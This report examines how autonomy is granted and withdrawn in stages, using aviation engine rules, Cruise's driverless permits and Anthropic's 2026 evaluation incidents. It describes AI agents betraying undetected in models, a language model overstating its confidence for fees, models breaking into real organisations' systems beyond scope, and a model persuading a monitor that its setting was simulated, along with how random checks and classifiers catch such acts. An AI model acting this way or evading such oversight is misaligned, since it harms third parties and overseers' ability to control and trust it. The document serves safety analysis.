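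People often extend trust gradually. Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) give the example of microcredit lenders, who lend more to borrowers in good standing. A lender soon notices when a borrower stops paying, and in the models the principal sees a betrayal immediately, but an AI agent's betrayal may stay hidden. An agent that can betray repeatedly without being discovered doesn't have to choose between a small gain now and a larger one later.

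In these models, the agent's type also never changes, whereas a provider may replace the AI model at any time. If there is a 10% chance of replacement each period and the agent places no value on its successor's gains, its effective δ falls from 0.905 to 0.814. The company can then raise the stakes by up to 23% a period before every bad agent prefers to wait. However, agents with x between about 5.4 and 10.5, which would otherwise have cooperated, now betray as well.

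The possibility that an agent's type will change can also preserve its motive to behave well. In 2004 Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson proved that a strategic player cannot keep a false reputation forever when types are fixed and outcomes are noisy, because the others eventually learn its type. If types can change, the others always have some doubt, so the player still has a reputation to maintain.

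An agent's record also includes its statements about its own confidence, which a wish to be trusted can distort. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it. The agent knows whether it will probably succeed, and reports high or low confidence. The user doesn't know how honest or able the agent is, and sees the outcome only after delegating. The game has two rounds, and the agent's honesty and ability are the same in both.

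Honest reporting is not an equilibrium in this game. If every agent were honest, the user would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck, so an agent would lose nothing by falsely reporting high confidence. A strategic agent always reports high confidence when its reputation is strong enough that the user would still trust it after a failure.

Arghal and colleagues then gave a language model the agent's role and told it its true chance of success. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. On real mathematics questions, the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy doubled from 9.6 to 19.2 percentage points when it played the game. The experiment shows that a model can respond to an incentive to overstate its confidence, but not that agents in use have one. A company could create one by counting requests for help against an agent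 when deciding whether to promote it. Such requests are valuable, and Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

### Evidence that keeps its value

A clean record under review shows that the agent can do the work, but the company has to observe unreviewed work to learn how the agent behaves without review. It can treat the clean record as a reason to try the next level of autonomy, then trace the first 3,000 unattended payments, as in its version of the 3+3 rule. Those payments may reveal errors that build on one another, as well as fraud if fraudsters respond quickly. A strategic agent could behave well until the tracing ends, so the company should continue to check a random sample of payments afterwards.

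The agent must not be able to tell which payments the company will check. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models a principal that hides from an AI whether a task is real or a test. With enough tests, the principal can screen out a misaligned AI, or discipline its behaviour in real use, as effectively as it likes. The refund company could hold a random tenth of payments for review and have the payment system give the agent the same answer whether or not a payment is held. If the reviewer recognises every harmful payment and acts at once, an agent that starts making them gets nine through on average before the first one is caught. With each refund limited to $3,000, those nine cost the company up to $27,000. If the company holds half of all payments, only one harmful payment gets through on average, but a good agent then saves $350 a day instead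 of $630.

A limit on losses works even when the record gives no information about the agent's intentions. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a single decision with an AI that is either fully aligned or fully hostile. A designer gives the AI some facts about patients, and it reports which groups need treatment. The designer can check the report against known totals, but a false report can still match them. If 40% of all patients need treatment, a hostile AI can claim that two-thirds of a group containing 60% of patients need it, when nobody in that group does.

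The designer can, however, limit how many patients the AI affects. Suppose 25% of patients need treatment, and the AI receives only a fact that separates 1% of patients from the rest. A hostile AI can then cause wrong treatment for at most 1% of patients, although an aligned one can do correspondingly little good. The AI acts only once in this model, which leaves no room for learning, and the worst case assumes that it knows everything relevant. The model supports giving an agent narrow autonomy at first, even if it has no record.

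The refund company can estimate its expected loss from the possibility that its agent behaves well under review but would deliberately make harmful payments without it. Suppose the company puts that chance at 1%. Clean reviewed refunds cannot lower it, because both kinds of agent produce them. With a random tenth of payments held and a $3,000 limit, the expected loss is 1% of $27,000, or $270, which is less than a good agent saves in a day. If the agent could instead empty a $10 million account with one payment, which would have a 90% chance of not being held, the expected loss would be $90,000, or nearly five months of savings at $630 a day. The payment system has to enforce the limit, because such an agent might ignore one that exists only in its instructions.

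## Autonomy granted and withdrawn: the record

A loss limit and random checks let the refund company give its agent more autonomy even when the agent's reviewed record is weak evidence of its reliability. Hardly anyone has run AI agents this way for long enough to judge the results. Aviation regulators and the Californian agencies that license driverless cars have more experience raising a machine's authority in stages and then cutting it. In 2026 Anthropic also withdrew, and partly restored, several of the settings in which its models act without a person's approval.

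### Twin-engine aircraft far from an airport

From 1953 American rules kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport at single-engine speed, in case the second engine stopped before the aircraft could land. In 1985 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to allow longer distances under a scheme called ETOPS, originally short for extended-range twin-engine operations. The agency permitted 120 minutes that year, 180 minutes from 1988 and more than 180 under rules it issued in 2007.

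The permitted distance depends on how often that type of engine shuts down in flight, counted across all airlines that use it on the same type of aircraft. The rates below come from the FAA's certification rules. The last column is the chance that the remaining engine also stops during the longest diversion, if the two engines fail independently.

| Longest diversion | Highest shutdown rate | Chance that the second engine stops too |
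|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 1 in 20,000 engine-hours | 1 in 10,000 |
| 180 minutes | 1 in 50,000 engine-hours | 1 in 17,000 |
| 330 minutes | 1 in 100,000 engine-hours | 1 in 18,000 |

The risk on the longest diversion falls even though the distance nearly triples. The refund company likewise raises its limit on unattended refunds in steps, and only as far as the proven error rate allows.

Double engine failures are far too rare to measure directly, but single shutdowns, the near misses of aviation, are common enough to count and seldom hurt anyone. The rules normally require a record of 250,000 engine-hours, which is still modest by the standards of the zero-failure bound. A fleet that just meets the 180-minute standard of one shutdown per 50,000 engine-hours would have five in that time, which is enough to conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 24,000. To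 support a rate below 1 in 50,000, the fleet could have no more than one. The FAA partly compensates by examining the cause of each shutdown and requiring manufacturers to correct it.

Under the FAA's 1988 guidance, an airline also needed about 12 consecutive months of its own experience with 120-minute operations before it could apply for 180-minute operations.

Extensive testing can substitute for a long service record. The FAA let the Boeing 777 fly 180-minute routes from its first weeks of service in 1995, after an unusually heavy programme of tests. In Bayesian terms, the tests gave the regulator a strong prior, so it needed little further evidence from passenger flights.

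The scheme sets a stricter threshold for granting a permission than for questioning it. An engine type needs a rate of 1 in 50,000 or lower for 180-minute flights, but an airline has to investigate only when its own 12-month average exceeds about 1 in 33,000. It must then report to the FAA within 30 days. The first figure covers the world fleet and the second a single airline, so the gap between them is only roughly the one that switching costs would justify.

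Crossing the line starts an investigation but does not automatically revoke anything. That is sensible for small fleets, which can cross it by chance. An airline with ten twin-engine aircraft might log 80,000 engine-hours a year, so a third shutdown would take it over the line. Even with an excellent true rate of one shutdown per 100,000 engine-hours, it would have about a 5% chance of three or more shutdowns in any year.

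The Boeing 787 entered service in October 2011, and in May 2014 the FAA approved it to fly up to 330 minutes from an airport. In April 2018 the agency cut that to 140 minutes for 787s with certain versions of the Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engine. Several of these engines had failed over the previous year, and inspections had found cracked blades in others. Rolls-Royce had then found that the blades in one row of the compressor could vibrate at high thrust until they cracked.

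When one engine stops, pilots increase the thrust on the other and may hold it there for hours. A first failure therefore made a second more likely. The FAA could not have learned this from the shutdown rate, because the arithmetic in the table assumes that failures are independent. An engine type could meet every threshold and still be unsafe on a long diversion. The FAA acted because it understood how the engine failed, without waiting for the statistics to worsen.

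The restriction was narrow, since the affected aircraft could still fly routes closer to airports and 787s with other engines kept their full range. The FAA imposed it without first inviting public comment. A quick decision was easier because airlines could tolerate flying longer routes or using other aircraft while Rolls-Royce redesigned the blade and fitted the new version engine by engine.

### Driverless cars in California

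In California, two agencies decide how companies may use self-driving cars. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may test cars with a safety driver, test them without one, or offer them to the public. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. The DMV's 2018 rules set no minimum mileage for public use, but a company had to certify that it had concluded from its own tests that the cars were safe.

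Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, moved up these stages in under three years. It received a permit to test without a driver in October 2020 and one for public use in September 2021. In June 2022 the commission let it charge fares at night in part of San Francisco, with up to 30 cars driving no faster than 30 miles per hour. On 10 August 2023 the commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and its competitor Waymo charge fares throughout the city at any hour, with no limit on the number of cars.

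John Reynolds, a commissioner who voted for the expansion, said the commission did not yet have the data to judge driverless cars against human drivers. San Francisco's fire department had reported dozens of cases that year of the cars getting in its way, but the commission had no rule for how much weight to give such near misses.

Cruise had reported about three million driverless miles by that summer, which was also too few to settle the matter. A dangerous fault that occurs on average once in five million miles has a 55% chance of not appearing in the first three million.

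The first cut came eight days after the expansion, when the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet following a collision with a fire engine. The company agreed to run no more than 50 cars by day and 150 by night. On 2 October a Cruise car seriously injured a pedestrian whom another driver had hit first. The DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the injury and 75 days after the expansion.

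Finding out what had happened took half of those 22 days. The DMV said that the video Cruise first showed it ended before the car's most harmful movement, and that it received the full recording on 13 October. Cruise disputed this. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video, that connection problems had interrupted it in some meetings, and that staff had not pointed out what it contained.

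The DMV gave two grounds for the suspension: the cars were not safe for the public, and the company had misrepresented safety information. The second ground casts doubt on the company's whole safety record, not just one accident. If a regulator comes to believe that a company reports only half of its serious failures, each clean mile counts for half as much as evidence of safety, including the miles the regulator had already credited.

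The DMV still let Cruise test with a safety driver, so it had moved the cars down one level of autonomy. It set no end date for the suspension and said it would restore the permits once Cruise met its requirements. It never restored them, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, almost 14 months after the suspension.

From July 2026, California law lets police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, which gives the DMV a regular record of minor errors. In 2025 the DMV proposed rules that would let it restrict a fleet's size, area or speed without suspending it. The rules would also require at least 50,000 test miles at each stage for cars. By the zero-failure bound, 50,000 miles without a crash support only the claim that the crash rate is below about 1 in 17,000 miles. That limit is roughly 30 times the human rate,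 so the requirement would screen out few systems except very poor ones.

Waymo kept its permits and continued to expand. In November 2025 the DMV approved a much larger area for its driverless cars in the Bay Area and Southern California.

### Anthropic's withdrawals in 2026

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills by having them break into simulated networks. To measure what the model itself can do, it switches off the safeguards that accompany its released models. An agent in these tests is allowed to attack anything it can reach, which is acceptable only if it can't reach the real world. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that some test environments had live internet access because of a misunderstanding between the company and an outside partner. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access,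 and neither Anthropic nor the partner knew that it did.

Nobody raised the agents' authority in stages in this case. The company had run tests of this kind since February 2025, and it relied on a configuration it had not checked closely enough instead of on evidence about the models.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, which prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its own records on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, when staff saw signs that some agents might have reached the internet. By the next day they had identified three incidents in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April, about three months before. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed anything, so it could not have relied on them to raise the alarm.

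Stopping the tests before the incidents were certain did little harm compared with another intrusion, because the pause lasted only weeks. The less obvious downside was that it interrupted a source of evidence about whether a new model is safe to release.

The first search covered 141,006 runs and missed an incident from January. Anthropic says it used an AI agent to find the runs in which internet access had been possible, and this method left out a set of records. Staff came across those records in August while preparing material for METR, which was to investigate independently. By then the January incident had gone unnoticed for at least six months. Anthropic next scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had a model read the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. That search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

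The evidence was already on file, and three of the four incidents were found within a day of someone looking, so rarity alone doesn't explain these delays.

Autonomy was restored at different speeds. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), internal cyber evaluations resumed after a brief pause. By then the company had built a classifier, a model that monitors for attempts to probe or leave the test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. The company had also moved high-risk tests to better-isolated systems.

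Outside partners could resume once they had accepted a set of practices:

- They isolate the test from the internet by default and verify this before every evaluation.
- They have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real runs begin.
- They confirm that the task is solvable, because agents with an impossible task tend to look for a way round it.
- They state in the instructions what the agent may and may not touch.
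- They monitor each run as it happens and end it if the agent goes beyond its scope.

Higher-risk training environments, in which a model learns by trial and error, stayed paused for several weeks. Most had reopened by 31 August. Some remained paused until a person could review each one, and others until a better classifier was ready. The company adapted the classifier for training so that models would not be rewarded for learning to evade it.

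In an earlier freeze, in April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month because it was creating them faster than it could check them. No known harm had preceded the freeze. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as tasks that a model could win by cheating. They reinstated each one only after a repair, and every repaired environment needed a new certificate. This is the correct response when the ability to check has broken down, because confidence should fall even if no error has appeared. The checks still missed some faults because reviewers sometimes dismissed genuine warnings as false alarms.

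The evidence behind these restorations includes Anthropic's tests of its new monitors on incidents it already knew about. The live blocking system caught those incidents reliably, but if we count the three main ones as independent tests, catching all three supports only the claim that the catch rate is above 37%. A different monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the most worrying incident because it accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated.

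The company also revised its view of the models. In July it had been cautiously encouraged when its newest model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. It later reran that model many times from points in the same record, and the attack continued in most reruns, which suggests that the original outcome was partly luck. In a simulated copy of another incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models' rate is a real improvement but still far too high to rely on the model's judgement alone.

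The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had a related problem in its cyber tests, where it deliberately gave agents internet access as standard practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and that AISI has since ended that practice. In Anthropic's first search, six of 141,006 runs involved an intrusion, or 1 in 23,500. The two figures count different things, and the larger search pooled many models and tasks, most of which offered no occasion for harm. Such a pooled rate reveals almost nothing about how an agent behaves in the conditions where it is most likely to fail.

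In October, Anthropic removed internet access from all its internal evaluations, having already disconnected some of its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes further unwanted actions on real websites, such as submitting a sensitive form or working around a restriction on data. The company judged these far less severe than the earlier intrusions, with minimal effect on the world. One action took place on 18 July but was discovered only on 28 September, 72 days later. The company gave no date for restoring access, but Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) quotes its condition: confirmation that its safeguards and monitoring can stop such behaviour.

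Withdrawing internet access makes the tests safer but less informative. An agent without internet access cannot misuse it, so a clean record in a sealed test is weak evidence of how the agent will behave when it later works online. Anthropic had called in July for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against risk. A simulated internet is one compromise, though it gives an agent more reason to think its environment is not real.

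### Fixed waiting periods

Each time Anthropic restored autonomy, it first had to meet conditions, and it decided for itself when it had met them. A law could set a waiting period instead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, proposed legislation under which a laboratory would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

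One way to judge how long a wait should be is to look at how long past problems took to surface. At Anthropic, the action of 18 July took 72 days to surface. The first of the April incidents took between 85 and 114 days, depending on its exact date, and the January incident took at least six months. A 60-day wait would have ended before any of these problems surfaced. A 90-day wait would have been long enough for the July action, but long enough for an April incident only if it happened in the last few days of the month.

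But those delays reflect how little anyone was searching, and a laboratory that searched its records continuously would find problems sooner. How much evidence a wait produces depends on how many tasks the model performs and how many of them staff check. Suppose a model commits a serious unsanctioned act once in 23,500 runs, and staff check every run. They need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such act. At 1,000 runs a day that takes 70 days, which falls within Amodei's range. At 10,000 a day it takes a week, and at 100 a day nearly two years.

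The argument for granting autonomy based on evidence rather than after a fixed wait is that a good agent with heavy traffic should not wait as long as one that nobody has used. At the refund desk, a 60-day wait would cost $42,000 in unnecessary review if the agent is good, while the nine-day test costs $6,300. If the provider replaced the model every two months, a fixed 60-day wait would prevent any model from gaining autonomy.

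The main argument for a fixed period is that outsiders can easily verify a date, but can't easily verify that a laboratory's monitoring is good enough. A company under commercial pressure may persuade itself that a condition is met. Competitors are also more likely to accept a delay if they can see that everyone observes it. Some checks also take calendar time, however much traffic there is. METR's initial agreement with Anthropic ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend, so a 60-day wait would leave four days to act on the findings.

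If a flawed model helps design and train its successor, the successor may inherit the flaw, and revoking the first model's permission would not remove it. A delay that would be wasteful for an agent that handles refunds may therefore be worthwhile here.

Neither a date nor a condition is safe alone, because a date can pass without anyone having examined the agent's runs, and a condition can be met on paper in an afternoon. The 1988 ETOPS guidance required both a year's experience and a low engine shutdown rate. A law along Amodei's lines could likewise set a minimum period and a required number of examined runs, and extend the wait until the laboratory had met both.

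### Permissions that expire

A waiting period delays a grant, and an expiry date ends one. Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, proposes that security teams keep a table of what their AI agents may do, with a row for each job in which a mistake would be costly or hard to reverse. For each row, the security leader records five decisions:

- how independently the agent may act, set separately for actions such as reading, sending and deleting
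- which person answers for the agent's actions
- where a person approves, overrides or reverses an action
- what harm remains possible, and what limits it
- which events reopen the decision, and on what date the permission ends

The idea comes from security practice, where teams give exceptions to their rules an end date. Such end dates are less common for AI. Zeltser cites a 2026 survey by SANS, a security training organisation, in which 41% of organisations used generative AI for security work under a strict policy and 39% used it informally with no policy.

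In a summary of the method, Zeltser gives the example of an agent that deletes phishing emails from staff mailboxes. The agent starts under supervision and gains autonomy when its record supports it. The team might withdraw the permission if the agent removes two legitimate messages in a quarter, and it also reconsiders the decision after a significant change of model.

If an agent loses autonomy after a set number of harmful errors per quarter, that number needs adjusting to the volume of work. A good refund agent handling 1,000 refunds a day makes about nine such errors in 90 days, so with a limit of two it would lose its autonomy after 20 days on average. At 20 refunds a day, even a degraded agent would make fewer than two in a quarter.

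The expiry date ends the permission even if no evidence arrives to trigger a review. Without an expiry date, the permission would continue, as some accelerated drug approvals did for years while the confirming trials ran late.

The expiry date on an agent's permissions has to match how fast the agent drifts. For a good refund agent that drifts once every 60 days on average, the limit was 18 days if the company received no information about errors. If the company renewed permissions only once a quarter, it would lose about $54,000 per quarter on average, because the expected losses after the agent degrades are far larger than the gains before. Regular audits would justify a much later expiry date.

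Renewal can become a formality, just as approval of single actions does. A leader with 40 rows to renew on the same morning may sign them all without checking them. An expiry date therefore does little unless renewal requires evidence gathered since the last renewal, such as results from an audited sample or a set of planted errors.

### Comparing the cases

In aviation and in San Francisco, raising the permission to its highest level took two to three years, while cutting it took weeks at most once the regulator understood the problem. Anthropic stopped its evaluations the day it saw the first signs of a problem. Most of the delay came before the problems were discovered. Slow procedure, which delayed the withdrawal of drugs, added little, perhaps because each of these bodies could act before resolving any objections.

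The cases do not fit the theory of drift very well. The Trent 1000's blades had a design flaw that led to cracks as they wore. Anthropic's test environments had been open from the start, and nothing suggests that Cruise's software had got worse before the October accident. In all three cases, wider use exposed a weakness that already existed when permission was granted. A detector for falling reliability would not have caught these weaknesses, but a trial under more realistic conditions might have.

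These cases were all chosen because someone withdrew a permission, so they can't show how often staged autonomy fails. Most aircraft types with ETOPS approval never had a cut like the 787's. The cases also can't show how much was lost through caution, because nobody recorded the flights, journeys or tests that an earlier grant would have allowed. The delays before discovery are probably too short as well, because the table can't include problems nobody has found yet. A list drawn up in July, for example, would not have included the January incident.

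Much of the evidence also comes from the organisations whose conduct is in question. Anthropic wrote the accounts of its own failures and corrected the first within six weeks. Five independent, randomly chosen cases that all showed the same pattern would support only the conclusion that it holds more than 55% of the time. These five are neither random nor independent, because three come from one company in one year.

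| Case | Evidence for the grant | Time to grant | From first known failure to discovery | From discovery to withdrawal | Terms of restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 787 with Trent 1000 engines, 330 minutes cut to 140 | Low shutdown rates, tests and design analysis | 2 years 7 months from entry into service | About a year of engine failures before the cause was clear | Short, but exact date of discovery not public | Redesigned blades, engine by engine |
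| Cruise in San Francisco | The company's own certification, with no minimum mileage | 2 years 10 months from first driverless permit to fares at all hours | 11 days until the DMV had the full video | 11 days | The DMV's satisfaction, no date; never restored |
| Anthropic's cyber evaluations | An assumption that the environment was sealed | No stages | About three months for the April incidents, at least six for January's | Same day, on first signs | Better isolation and live blocking; running again by 31 August |
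| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Automated checks, with human review of those flagged | No stages | No separate failure; paused after the July discoveries | Within weeks | New classifier for most; manual review or a better classifier for the rest |
| Internet access in Anthropic's internal evaluations | None stated | No stages | 72 days | At most 11 days | Confirmation that safeguards stop such actions, no date |
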